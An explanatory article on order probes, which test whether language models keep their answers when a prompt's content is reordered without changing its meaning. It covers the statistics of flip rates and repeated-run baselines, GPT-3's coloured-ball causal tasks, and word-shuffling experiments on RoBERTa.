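# Reordering a prompt without changing its content, as a test of how a language model reasons

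## How an order probe works

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on the text it has received so far. That text, the prompt, has to come in some order, even when the order carries no information. For example, one prompt might read, "Nina is taller than Omar. Omar is taller than Priya. Priya is taller than Quinn. Is Nina taller than Quinn?" Another might ask the same question after giving the facts as, "Priya is taller than Quinn. Nina is taller than Omar. Omar is taller than Priya." The correct answer is yes both times. If a model answers yes to one prompt and no to the other, what does that reveal about how it reaches its answers?

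An order probe is a set of prompts that contain the same material in different orders. Investigators use it to see what the model's answer depends on.

### The logic of the test

Call the original prompt x, the reordered prompt π(x), and the model's answer to a prompt f. A reordering is content-preserving if it leaves the meaning and the correct answer as they were. For any such reordering, a model that answers from content alone satisfies

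f(π(x)) = f(x).

A flip, that is, a change of answer between two orderings of the same item, violates the equation.

Reordering sentences can change a prompt's content, so each reordering needs to be checked. The three comparisons above can go in any order. But if one of them were replaced with "He is taller than Priya", "he" would refer to someone in the sentence before it, and shuffling the sentences might change the problem. Sentences that report events raise a similar difficulty, because readers tend to assume the events happened in the order they are described.

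Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, call order independence a necessary requirement for reasoning, but it is not a sufficient one. Once the investigator has ruled out chance, a flip refutes the claim that the answer depends on content alone. A stable answer is much weaker evidence, because a model that answers yes to everything never flips. A model that has found a good shortcut never flips either, and Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that questions about the two ends of a chain offer one. Nina appears in only one sentence, as the taller person. Because the question is about the two ends of the chain, that sentence is enough to answer it, and a model that relied on it would be right under all six orderings without ever linking one comparison to the next.

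Jiang and Zhai note that a flip between two answers also cannot show whether the model went wrong in representing the problem or in drawing a conclusion from that representation. In the example, the model's internal record of who is taller than whom may be wrong, or the model may have drawn a wrong conclusion from a correct record.

The idea behind an order probe is older than language models. In software engineering, metamorphic testing checks how a program's outputs relate to each other when the tester transforms the inputs. It is most useful when nobody can verify a single output independently. For example, a tester who doesn't know the length of the shortest route from A to B in a network of two-way roads can still check that the program returns the same length from B to A. Jiang and Zhai cite a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu for this technique. They also cite CheckList,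 a set of behavioural tests for language models that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. CheckList includes invariance tests, in which the output should stay the same after an edit, and directional tests, in which it should change in a known direction. An order probe is an invariance test in which the edit changes only the order of the prompt's parts.

### How order reaches the output

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks whose layers repeatedly mix information between tokens through an operation called attention. Liu and Chu (2026) describe the steps in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. The model converts each token into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and adds a positional encoding, which marks the token's position in the sequence. (Many recent models encode position inside the attention operation instead.) In each layer, attention updates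 each token's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors for that token and the tokens before it, because a causal mask excludes later tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to predict the next token.

Without the encoding and the mask, order would have no effect, because attention would compute the weight between two tokens from their vectors alone, regardless of position. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves layer by layer that permuting the input tokens would then permute the outputs in the same way and change nothing else, a property called permutation equivariance. This property requires that every token can attend to every other. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) derives the same result for a single attention operation and adds that it fails under a causal mask.

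To show why, the table lists which tokens each token can draw on in two four-token prompts, "red blue green ?" and "green blue red ?".

| Token | In "red blue green ?" | In "green blue red ?" |
|---|---|---|
| red | red | green, blue, red |
| blue | red, blue | green, blue |
| green | red, blue, green | green |
| ? | all four | all four |

The question mark can attend to the same four tokens in either order. Without positional encoding, the first layer computes the same result at the question mark for both prompts. The results differ starting at the second layer, because the vector for "green" now contains information from "red" and "blue" in one order but only from "green" in the other.

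*Transformer Dissection* (2019) contains the original proof that masked attention is sensitive to order. It also reports a suggestive experiment in which removing the positional encodings from a translation system's masked attention lowered its score only from 34.71 to 34.49. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) trained small six-layer transformers with a causal mask and no positional encodings. The networks still learned tasks that require order, such as reversing a string of digits, generally with more than 90% accuracy on new examples. Zuo and colleagues suggest this is because each position mixes almost the same tokens as its neighbour, so neighbouring vectors resemble each other more than distant ones do, and the degree of resemblance could indicate position. They found this pattern of resemblance after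 a single attention layer, even in networks with random weights.

Order can therefore affect the output by two routes, but neither makes a flip inevitable, since training can produce a network whose answers barely respond to position on a given task. A stable answer also doesn't imply stable internal states. Liu and Chu put the same questions into 12 templates with the same meaning and measured the distance between the resulting vectors in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. The distance grew from close to zero to about 70 through the layers. They also show that the change in the log probability of the next token is, to a first approximation, at most this distance multiplied by the size of the gradient (how steeply the log probability responds to small changes in the vector). This is only an upper limit, so the answer can stay the same even when the distance is large. Their templates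 differ in wording as well as arrangement, but the distinction between stable answers and stable internal states also applies to reordered prompts. An order probe observes only the answers, so on its own it can test for answer invariance (the same answer under every ordering) but not representation invariance (the same internal states under every ordering).

### Examples, written reasoning and internal states

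Investigators run order probes under several prompting conditions, including zero-shot and few-shot prompting. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives the question with no worked examples. In few-shot prompting, a few solved examples precede the question, and these can also be reordered. Guan and colleagues ran each of their tasks under both conditions, using the original order and a shuffled order in each. Investigators can use this crossed design to tell whether worked examples reduce the effect of order or only raise accuracy under both orders.

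Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The model generates each step from the prompt and the steps before it, so reordering the prompt can change the written reasoning as well as the final answer. Researchers study the model's internal states with activation patching, in which they copy states from one run into another to see which ones change the output.

### Measuring a change

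The most common measure is accuracy under each ordering, but it can hide most of the changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions with the prompts in order A, then again in order B. It gets 70 right each time, but 40 of its answers change, 20 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right.

| | Right in order B | Wrong in order B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in order A | 50 | 20 | 70 |
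| Wrong in order A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy is the same in both orders, but the answer changed on 40 of the 100 items, so the flip rate (the share of items whose answer changes) is 40%.

The cells of the table are paired outcomes, the joint results on two orderings of one item. Jiang and Zhai write R for the share of items with both answers right, D for both wrong and U for exactly one right, so that

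R + D + U = 1 and mean accuracy = R + U/2.

In the example, R is 0.50, D is 0.10 and U is 0.40, which gives a mean accuracy of 0.70. Jiang and Zhai also prove that the two accuracies fix R only within a range. With 70% accuracy under each order, R can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and the flip rate for yes/no questions can be anywhere from 60% down to zero. They found such offsetting changes in OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which lost 278 items and gained 314, although their second version of each prompt rewords some facts as well as reordering them. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired data, can miss these changes because it compares the number of losses with the number of gains, so 20 losses and 20 gains look like no effect.

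The flip rate also has limits. A model with a flip rate of 10% on 100 items could be right on both orderings of the other 90, or wrong on both. With more than two possible answers, a model can also flip from one wrong answer to another, which raises the flip rate without changing U.

Answers can also agree by chance. If a model says yes to 90% of all prompts, two unrelated answers will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Jiang and Zhai correct for this by subtracting the expected agreement from the observed agreement and dividing by the largest possible improvement, which is one minus the expected agreement. A corrected score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a score of 0 means the answers agree no more often than the model's preference for yes would produce. The score is undefined for a model that always gives the same answer, which is reasonable because such a model's answers contain no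 evidence about order.

### The repeated-run baseline

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The repeated-run baseline is how often the answer changes when an investigator runs the identical prompt again. Suppose a model gets an item right with probability 0.8 on each independent run. The probability that one of two runs is right and the other wrong is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If reordering the prompt also changed correctness 32% of the time, that would not show that order affects correctness.

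A demonstration by Guan and colleagues needs this control. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to pick the smarter of two children, a son who builds Lego castles from instructions or a daughter who designs Lego gardens. The model chose whichever child came first in the list of options, as it would if it preferred the first option. But they describe one call for each order, and a model choosing at random would also have given two different answers half the time.

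The investigator has to measure the baseline by sending the same prompts again and counting how many answers flip, because the model's overall accuracy doesn't determine it. A model with 80% accuracy has a baseline of 32% if it has a 0.8 chance of getting each item right. But if it always gets the same four-fifths of the items right and never the rest, the baseline is zero, and a flip rate of even 5% would be informative.

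Repeating only the original order may not be enough either. Jiang and Zhai, who repeat their original prompts, caution that the model may be less certain under the altered presentation, and that repeated sampling of both would be stronger evidence. Let p be the probability of a correct answer to one item under the original order and q the probability under the new order. With independent runs, correctness differs between the orders with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This equals the average of the two baselines, 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), plus (p − q)². If reordering lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.5, correctness changes on 50% of pairs, against an average baseline of 41%, which is an excess of 9 points, or (0.3)². A drop from 0.8 to 0.7 produces an excess of only one point, which few experiments could detect from single pairs of answers. Effects of that size are better measured by running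 each order many times and estimating p and q directly.

### Variation at temperature zero

Researchers often try to avoid the problem by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero. The model then always takes the token with the highest score. Even at this setting, the baseline often stays above zero, though in principle it should not.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. For one test, it ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

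The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its arithmetic routines add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size, which varies with traffic. This slightly shifts the scores of the candidate tokens, and when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

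The effect on measured accuracy can be large. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary in a 32-bit format. Long chains of thought are especially vulnerable because one changed token early on can change everything after it. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same processor gives identical results every time. Under either explanation, a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers to identical prompts.

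How often this happens in a given setting is hard to predict. In a small controlled test, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a model's output when a prompt is run alone with its output when the same prompt is run in a batch. The text diverged at token 58 in a batch of eight but matched in batches of 32 and 128. An investigator using a commercial service cannot control the batch, so they have to measure the baseline even at temperature zero. An investigator running an open model can fix the order of the arithmetic and bring the baseline to zero. Any flip then comes from the change to the prompt, though if two answers were almost tied, an extra space might have flipped the item just as easily.

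## Coloured balls: switching two sentences in GPT-3's prompt

In June 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tom Lieberum, in *Investigating causal understanding in LLMs*, used an order probe to test whether GPT-3, an OpenAI model, answers questions about cause and effect from the content of a prompt or from its form. GPT-3 is now outdated, and Hobbhahn and Lieberum expected later models to solve their problems from content. The design is still useful because each step rules out a shortcut that the previous step allowed. It also has a gap, which a reader pointed out and some later experiments avoid.

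### The prompts

The simplest problem describes three balls. The switched version exchanges the first two sentences.

| | Normal order | Switched order |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | The blue ball hit the red ball. | The red ball hit the green ball. |
| Second sentence | The red ball hit the green ball. | The blue ball hit the red ball. |
| Third sentence | The green ball fell into the hole. | The green ball fell into the hole. |
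| Question | Which ball started the chain? | Which ball started the chain? |

The prompt then calls for a three-word answer, and the intended answer is "the blue ball" both times. In other versions, the question is which ball was second in the chain or which ball fell into the hole. The question about the hole requires no reasoning about the chain, because the answer is in the third sentence.

GPT-3 might use knowledge about how balls behave even in this problem, so Hobbhahn and Lieberum wrote a version with invented words, in which a "schleep" hits a "blubb" and the blubb hits a "baz". They also wrote a harder version with a chain of five balls, in which they put the sentences in random order instead of switching two.

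Two further tasks do rely on everyday knowledge. They come from BIG-bench, a collection of language model tests that Google maintains. In one, the model reads "My car got dirty. I washed the car." and has to copy out the sentence that states the cause. The switched version puts the sentence about washing first. In the other task, the model chooses between two statements, "I washed the car because my car got dirty" and "My car got dirty because I washed the car". The switch changes only the order in which these two statements appear.

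### Setting form against content

If GPT-3 always named the first ball in the prompt, it would correctly identify the start of the chain in the normal order but would answer "red" in the switched order. Switching the two sentences in a prompt with no worked examples therefore tests whether GPT-3 follows this rule.

When the prompt included worked examples, Hobbhahn and Lieberum first switched the sentences in both the examples and the question. This leaves a different shortcut open, because the model could learn from the examples where the answer appears and copy the ball in that position in the question, without working out which ball hit which. They describe this as copying the second colour. Strictly, the blue ball is the third ball in the switched prompt, at the start of the second sentence, but copying from that position would still give the right answer every time.

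They then gave the examples in one order and the question in the other, so the position that held the answer in the examples held the wrong ball in the question. The table shows the answer each rule predicts when the question is which ball started the chain; the correct answer is blue in every case.

| Order of examples | Order of question | Answer from content | Name the first ball | Copy from the answer's place in the examples |
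|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | Normal | Blue | Blue | No prediction |
| No examples | Switched | Blue | Red | No prediction |
| Normal | Normal | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Switched | Switched | Blue | Red | Blue |
| Normal | Switched | Blue | Red | Red |
| Switched | Normal | Blue | Blue | Red |

The predictions depend on the question. If the question is which ball came second, the correct answer is red, and a model that always names the first ball mentioned would be wrong in the normal order and right in the switched one. Averaging over several questions can therefore hide part of the effect of switching the sentences.

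A model could answer correctly in all six conditions by picking the blue ball simply because the prompt mentions it only once, while the red and green balls each appear twice. As with questions about the two ends of a chain of comparisons, perfect scores would not have shown that GPT-3 followed the chain.

### What GPT-3 did

Hobbhahn and Lieberum tested four versions of GPT-3, called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, with zero, one or five examples. OpenAI had not published their sizes, but outside estimates ran from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the normal order, accuracy rose with model size and the number of examples. The models were better at naming the first and last balls than the middle one.

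Switching the order lowered the largest model's zero-shot accuracy considerably, especially for the balls and the invented words. The switch made little difference when the prompt included one or five examples in the same switched order. This could be because the examples helped the model understand the problem, or because they showed it which place to copy from.

The crossed conditions, in which the examples and the question came in different orders, help to separate these explanations. In them, the largest model's accuracy fell by about 0.2 on average, and the fall seemed larger for the BIG-bench tasks than for the balls. A model that used only content would have lost no accuracy, while one that only copied from the position where the answer appeared in the examples would have got nearly every crossed question about the start of the chain wrong. GPT-3 fits neither description, and Hobbhahn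 and Lieberum take the result as preliminary evidence that it did not answer fully from content.

Models sometimes did worse with five examples than with one. This happened on questions about the first ball or word, and in the largest model's average across tasks when the examples were switched and the question was normal. More examples had helped when the orders matched, so Hobbhahn and Lieberum see this as mild support for the idea that extra examples "baited" the model into following the layout.

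The five-ball results are harder to interpret. Only the largest model produced usable answers. It was nearly always right about the first and last balls but less reliable about those in between. In the crossed conditions, it seemed to get the later balls right more often. Hobbhahn and Lieberum could not explain this, but they suspect that the random order of the examples contributed.

All these results are accuracies. They don't include how many answers changed when the sentences were switched, or how many change when the same prompt is run again, so more answers may have changed than the 0.2 fall in accuracy suggests.

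### The guess about induction heads

Hobbhahn and Lieberum suggest that a failure of induction heads might lead the model to give the first answer that fits the pattern, such as the first colour. Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, are units in the model's attention layers that continue repeated patterns. If token A came before token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the score of B.

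The simplest form of this mechanism, literal copying, does not explain the crossed results. In one of their prompts, the worked example ends with the answer "The blue ball" and the new problem involves yellow, red and green balls. Literal copying would produce "blue", which is not in the new problem. A model would need to match positions in the layout as well as tokens to pick out the ball in the corresponding place.

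Hobbhahn and Lieberum had planned to examine GPT-3's internal workings, but they had no access to its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Public models such as GPT-J performed too poorly on the tasks to be useful substitutes. The induction-head explanation therefore remained a guess.

### Sentence order read as time order

When Hobbhahn, Lieberum and Seiler presented the study at a NeurIPS workshop later in 2022, their abstract described changing the presentation "while keeping the meaning constant". A commenter on the original post of *Investigating causal understanding in LLMs* doubted that the switch preserves the meaning. If the sentences are in time order, the switched prompt describes the red ball hitting the green ball, then the blue ball hitting the red ball, and then the green ball falling into the hole. The blue ball moves too late to have started the sequence,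 so "the red ball" is a reasonable answer.

The commenter argued that people answer "blue" because they assume all three events form a single chain, and that this order is an unnatural way to describe one. When the commenter added "and it started moving" to the sentence about the blue ball hitting the red one, a GPT model answered that the blue ball started the chain. The added words suggest that the red ball was at rest until then, which makes it hard to read the first sentence as an earlier event. One of the authors replied that the phrasing "might not be as precise as we intended". When asked later about repeating the study with Meta's LLaMA models, the author had no plans to do so and was "a little unhappy with the experimental design".

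The objection relies on the convention that people usually mention events in the order they happened. "She sat down and opened the letter" suggests that she sat down first, although "and" has no such meaning in "She owns a cat and a dog". Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025), in *ExpliCa*, call an order of mention iconic if it follows the order of events, as in "It rained, so the match stopped", and anti-iconic if it reverses that order, as in "The match stopped because it rained". Words such as "because", "after" and "had" let a writer depart from time order without confusing readers, but the switched ball prompt contains none of them.

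Language models pick up this convention to some degree. *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (2021) compares the probabilities that models assign to "before" and "after". The models strongly preferred "after" at the start of a sentence, where it puts the events in time order, but were split roughly evenly between the two words in the middle of a sentence, where "before" puts them in order. *Burn After Reading* (2025) reports a similar tendency in models that handle both images and text. These models judged statements about a sequence of pictures more accurately when the statements mentioned the events in the same order as the pictures.

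Longer texts follow the convention much less closely. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023) found that only 1,866 of 3,333 pairs of events in a set of annotated articles, or 56%, appeared in time order. Sentence order is therefore a weak guide to time in articles, where other wording can mark the sequence. It matters more in a prompt of three sentences with no other clue. An investigator can check for this problem by asking people first. For example, the annotators in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) could mark the order of two events as too hard to tell.

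The objection offers another explanation for the fall in zero-shot accuracy. It could also explain why switching had little effect when the examples were switched too, since those examples show that the sentences need not follow time order, and the result for normal examples followed by a switched question, since those examples encourage a chronological reading. But it does not explain why accuracy fell with switched examples and a normal question, because the normal question describes a single chain that starts with the blue ball, and its sentences are already in time order. That condition is therefore the better evidence that GPT-3 followed the layout of the examples.

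The two car-washing tasks differ in a similar way. In one, the switch can change the meaning, since "I washed the car. My car got dirty." may well describe a car that got dirty again after washing. In the other, each statement contains its own causal claim, marked by "because", so switching the statements changes neither claim.

### Inferring cause from order of mention

A model might also learn order effects during training. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, tested this by training Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on artificial texts about events with names such as "event1". Two datasets stated the same facts in different orders. When X happened before Y, one always mentioned X first ("X preceded Y") and the other always mentioned Y first ("Y followed X"). They then tested the model on pairs in which X caused Y, letting it choose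 between X causing Y, Y causing X and no causal relation. The table gives the share of these pairs for which the model correctly chose X as the cause.

| Order of mention in training | Test wording "X causes Y" | Test wording "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| X first | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| Y first | 0% | 100% |

Joshi and colleagues call this the position heuristic and describe it as inferring that the event mentioned first is the cause. But after training on "X preceded Y", the model almost always preferred "X is caused by Y", which makes X the effect, to "Y is caused by X". This suggests that it chose the statement that mentioned the events in the same order as in training, regardless of which event was given as the cause.

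Larger versions of Llama 2 had the same problem, but reversing the order of mention in as little as 10% of the training sentences reduced the models' reliance on that order. The models then made a different error, the post hoc fallacy, inferring from "X happened before Y" that X caused Y. Larger models made this error more often. Adding explicit statements about which events did and did not cause others reduced this error.

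The same fallacy can occur in practical systems. *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory* (2026) describes a model that revised its own instructions for answering questions about past conversations so that answers would list events chronologically. This made sequences clearer, but the model sometimes treated an earlier event as the cause of a later one. It then revised the instructions again so that it would require an explicit causal link and decline to answer without one.

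Among experiments on prompts, the closest successor to the ball experiment is in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had a language model turn each of several chains of events into a short story, told either from first cause to last effect or in reverse. One reverse story begins with a charity fundraiser, then describes the wine tasting that made it possible, and then the art exhibition that led to the wine tasting. Unlike the switched ball prompt, it states each causal link outright. Some of the researchers tried to reconstruct the original chains from 100 of the stories, without having seen the chains, and succeeded for 98%. This makes it much less likely that reversing a story changed its content.

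OpenAI's GPT-4o answered questions about the forward stories very well but did worse on the reverse stories, where it often assumed that the event that came earlier in the story was the cause. The gap grew as the chain got longer, and neither worked examples nor chain of thought closed it. Yamin and colleagues found a similar gap when they built stories from sentences on Wikipedia and other websites.

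Yamin and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write out the whole causal chain, and then read the answers directly off that chain. Accuracy on the reverse stories rose to the level of the forward ones. When they gave the chain back to the model along with the story and asked it to answer, the improvement disappeared. GPT-4o could evidently recover the correct chain from a reverse story, so an inability to work out the order does not explain its wrong answers to direct questions. They conjecture that building the chain makes the model reason over the whole story, and that it returns to the shortcut when it is given the story again.

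Their results also support the use of invented words in the ball study. In stories built from real causal relations, the model was right about 99.8% of pairs that agreed with its prior knowledge but only 67.2% of pairs that conflicted with it. These stories were all in forward order, so reversal did not cause the difference.

Miliani and colleagues separated time from cause more directly. They joined 600 pairs of sentences with "then", "after", "so" and "because", in both orders, and had 15 native English speakers rate each of the 4,800 results. They compared seven models with these ratings, and the best, GPT-4o, had an accuracy below 0.80. In the detailed comparison, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma did best when the cause came first and "so" was the right connective. They did worse with "because" and "then". With "then", models often mistook a sequence in time for a causal relation.

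Changing the grammar of a question can also change a model's answer. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) compared "Does A cause B?" with "Is B caused by A?" and reports that consistency dropped markedly when the proposed relation ran in the wrong direction. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) varied sentence patterns as well as word order across models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and also found that order mattered. Both studies changed the grammar along with the order, so their results don't isolate the effect of order.

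### Stories told out of order in 2026

Recent models still have trouble with events told out of sequence. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can identify how events in a story relate in time. The table gives their accuracy on pairs of events in which one came before the other.

| Model | Story tells the earlier event first | Story tells the later event first |
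|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.543 | 0.415 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.436 | 0.282 |
| Gemini | 0.450 | 0.214 |
| Qwen | 0.257 | 0.175 |

When the story told the later event first, about three-quarters of the wrong answers from DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini followed the order of telling. For Qwen the share was 47%, so its errors showed no such clear pattern. Video models have similar difficulty. In *NEST* (2026), five of seven models scored zero at identifying relations that involve flashbacks, though some of those five did better on event relations in general.

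The models also received a list of the events, and the order of that list could influence them too, which complicates the comparison in the table. The researchers therefore tested each list order with each story order, much as Hobbhahn and Lieberum did with the order of the examples and the order of the question. When the list contradicted the true sequence, Gemini's accuracy was low for both story orders, at 0.375 and 0.232, which suggests that it relied on the list. For the strongest models, the hard cases were those in which the list and the story both put the later event first.

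## Shuffled words within a sentence

Some reorderings of a sentence's words keep its meaning. "Yesterday she left" and "She left yesterday" describe the same event, so it is suspicious if the model's answer changes between them. Other reorderings change the meaning. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" use the same words, but "Did the man get hurt?" should get different answers, so an unchanged answer is suspicious. Some questions, such as "Did anyone get hurt?", have the same answer for both sentences. A random shuffle such as "man the bit dog the" has no clear meaning on which to base an answer.

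Around 2021, several groups found that models often gave the same answers even when the words in a sentence were randomly shuffled. In 2026, others found that moving phrases made models less accurate, even when the meaning stayed the same.

### One right answer in a hundred tries

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) used a task in which a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For example, the premise "Boats in daily use lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants" entails the hypothesis "There are boats close to bars and restaurants".

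The main model was RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer from Facebook that reads text but doesn't generate it. The researchers trained it on labelled pairs from the MNLI dataset to output one of the three labels. They then shuffled the words of each test premise and hypothesis separately, 100 times per pair, so that no word kept its original position. They left out pairs with very short sentences, which have too few distinct shuffles. In one version, the hypothesis about boats became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats", and RoBERTa still output entailment.

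RoBERTa labelled 90.6% of the original pairs correctly. For 98.7% of pairs, at least one of the 100 shuffles led to the correct label.

That second figure sounds striking, but a model that guessed at random would beat it. With three labels, a random guess is wrong two-thirds of the time, so the probability that at least one of q independent guesses is right is

1 − (2/3)^q.

A random guesser would get at least one shuffle right 98.3% of the time for q = 10, and practically 100% of the time for q = 100. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the figure approaches 100% as the number of shuffles grows, and that finding the successful shuffle requires knowing the right answer in advance. On its own, the 98.7% is not evidence that RoBERTa ignores word order. The remaining 1.3% of pairs, which RoBERTa got wrong in every shuffle, are more informative, because a random guesser would almost never be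 wrong 100 times in a row.

### What survives under stricter measures

Sinha and colleagues also report measures that are harder to satisfy by guessing. The table compares RoBERTa's results on MNLI with the scores of two imaginary models. One guesses at random, and the other has RoBERTa's accuracy on normal text but ignores word order.

| Measure | RoBERTa | Random guesser | Model that ignores order |
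|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with at least one shuffle right | 98.7% | Almost 100% | 90.6% |
| Pairs with more than a third of shuffles right | 79.4% | Just under 50% | 90.6% |
| Shuffles right when the original answer was right | 70.7% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Shuffles right when the original answer was wrong | 38.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

RoBERTa is somewhere between the two. For pairs it had labelled correctly, it also labelled 70.7% of the shuffles correctly, more than twice the rate of random guessing. For over 10% of pairs, it labelled all 100 shuffles correctly, which would essentially never happen by chance. RoBERTa could therefore often reach the right label without normal word order. But the other 29.3% of shuffles turned a right answer into a wrong one, so Sinha and colleagues overstate their finding when they call such models "largely insensitive" to word order.

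The stricter measures matter even more on ANLI, a dataset of questions written to defeat existing models. In its first part, RoBERTa was right on 45.6% of the original pairs, and it was right on at least one shuffled version of 89.7% of them. But it was right on more than a third of the shuffled versions for only 36.4% of pairs, which is worse than random guessing would do.

Two human experts labelled 200 shuffled pairs and got 58.1% and 37.8% right. RoBERTa scored 100% on the same pairs, but only because Sinha and colleagues had chosen shuffles that it labelled correctly. This selection weakens their conclusion that RoBERTa handles shuffled text much better than people do. On pairs whose original version RoBERTa had also labelled correctly, the better expert scored 64.9%, not far below RoBERTa's average of 70.7% over all shuffles of such pairs.

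The right answer for a shuffled pair is also unclear. Sinha and colleagues argue that a shuffled sentence states nothing that could be true or false, so a model should not be confident about it. They trained a version of RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs. Its accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91%, but the share of pairs with at least one successful shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. A model that gave every shuffled pair the same label would have a similar share, since each label is correct for roughly a third of the pairs. RoBERTa can evidently learn to tell shuffled text from normal text, but its usual training did not require it to treat them differently.

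### Are the words enough?

The model's answers may stay the same because the words, in any order, are enough to solve the task. A film review that contains "thrilling" is probably positive wherever the word appears.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested this on tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They trained three models from RoBERTa's family on each task. They kept only examples that a model had answered correctly, with equal numbers of the two possible answers, so accuracy started at 100% and guessing would give 50%. They then shuffled the words in one sentence of each example. In a second test, they swapped two nouns, which usually keeps the sentence grammatical but often changes its meaning.

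| Task | Accuracy after shuffling all words | Accuracy after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Does one text entail another? (RTE) | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| Is the review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 94.3% |

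Accuracy on the grammar task fell to chance, so these models can detect word order when the task requires it, which makes the task a useful control. The other results are less extreme than they look, because guessing alone scores 50%. The entailment models, for example, lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

Swapping two nouns is a better test than shuffling because the new sentence usually has a definite meaning. Pham and colleagues give the example of "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?", which becomes "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The new question no longer duplicates any question that the original did. Half of the question pairs in this test were duplicates before the swap. The models' accuracy of 86.9% means that they still called at least 74% of those pairs duplicates afterward, even if they labeled every other pair correctly. Some swaps,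 as in "cats and dogs", don't change the meaning, but there are probably too few of them to explain this result. The test is not very informative for film reviews, since swapping two nouns rarely makes a positive review negative.

To find the cues that the models used, Pham and colleagues also estimated each word's contribution to the answer by deleting words and measuring the change in the model's confidence. In four of the six tasks, the average contribution hardly changed after shuffling. But they chose examples that the model got right under five different shuffles, which are the cases where order mattered least. For film reviews, the sentiment of the single most important word predicted the sentence's label at least 60% of the time. In tasks with two sentences, some attention units matched similar words across the sentences regardless of position.

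*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports a similar control for much newer models. Reasoning models received a chain of thought for a competition mathematics problem and had to give the answer. Their accuracy was between 62% and 90% when the words of the chain were shuffled, but below 3% when each word was replaced by a random one, so the original words clearly carried the information. However, extracting an answer from finished reasoning is much easier than solving the problem, so the result doesn't show that the models could reason in any order.

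### Rebuilding the original order

Another explanation is that the model reconstructs the original order and answers from that. Most people can turn "ball the kicked girl the" into "the girl kicked the ball", because balls don't kick. A model that does the same would keep its answer because it has learned normal word order.

Sinha and colleagues found some support for this. They measured how closely the parts of speech around each word in a shuffled sentence matched those that usually surround it. Transformers were more likely to give the right label when the match was closer, but older kinds of neural network were not. Sinha and colleagues suggest that transformers may partly reconstruct a sentence from knowledge of which kinds of words go together.

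Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, tested how well a program could reconstruct a sentence from its shuffled words. The program starts with the words in random order, cuts the sequence at several points and rearranges the pieces. It keeps a new order if GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gives it a higher probability, and it repeats this until the probability stops rising.

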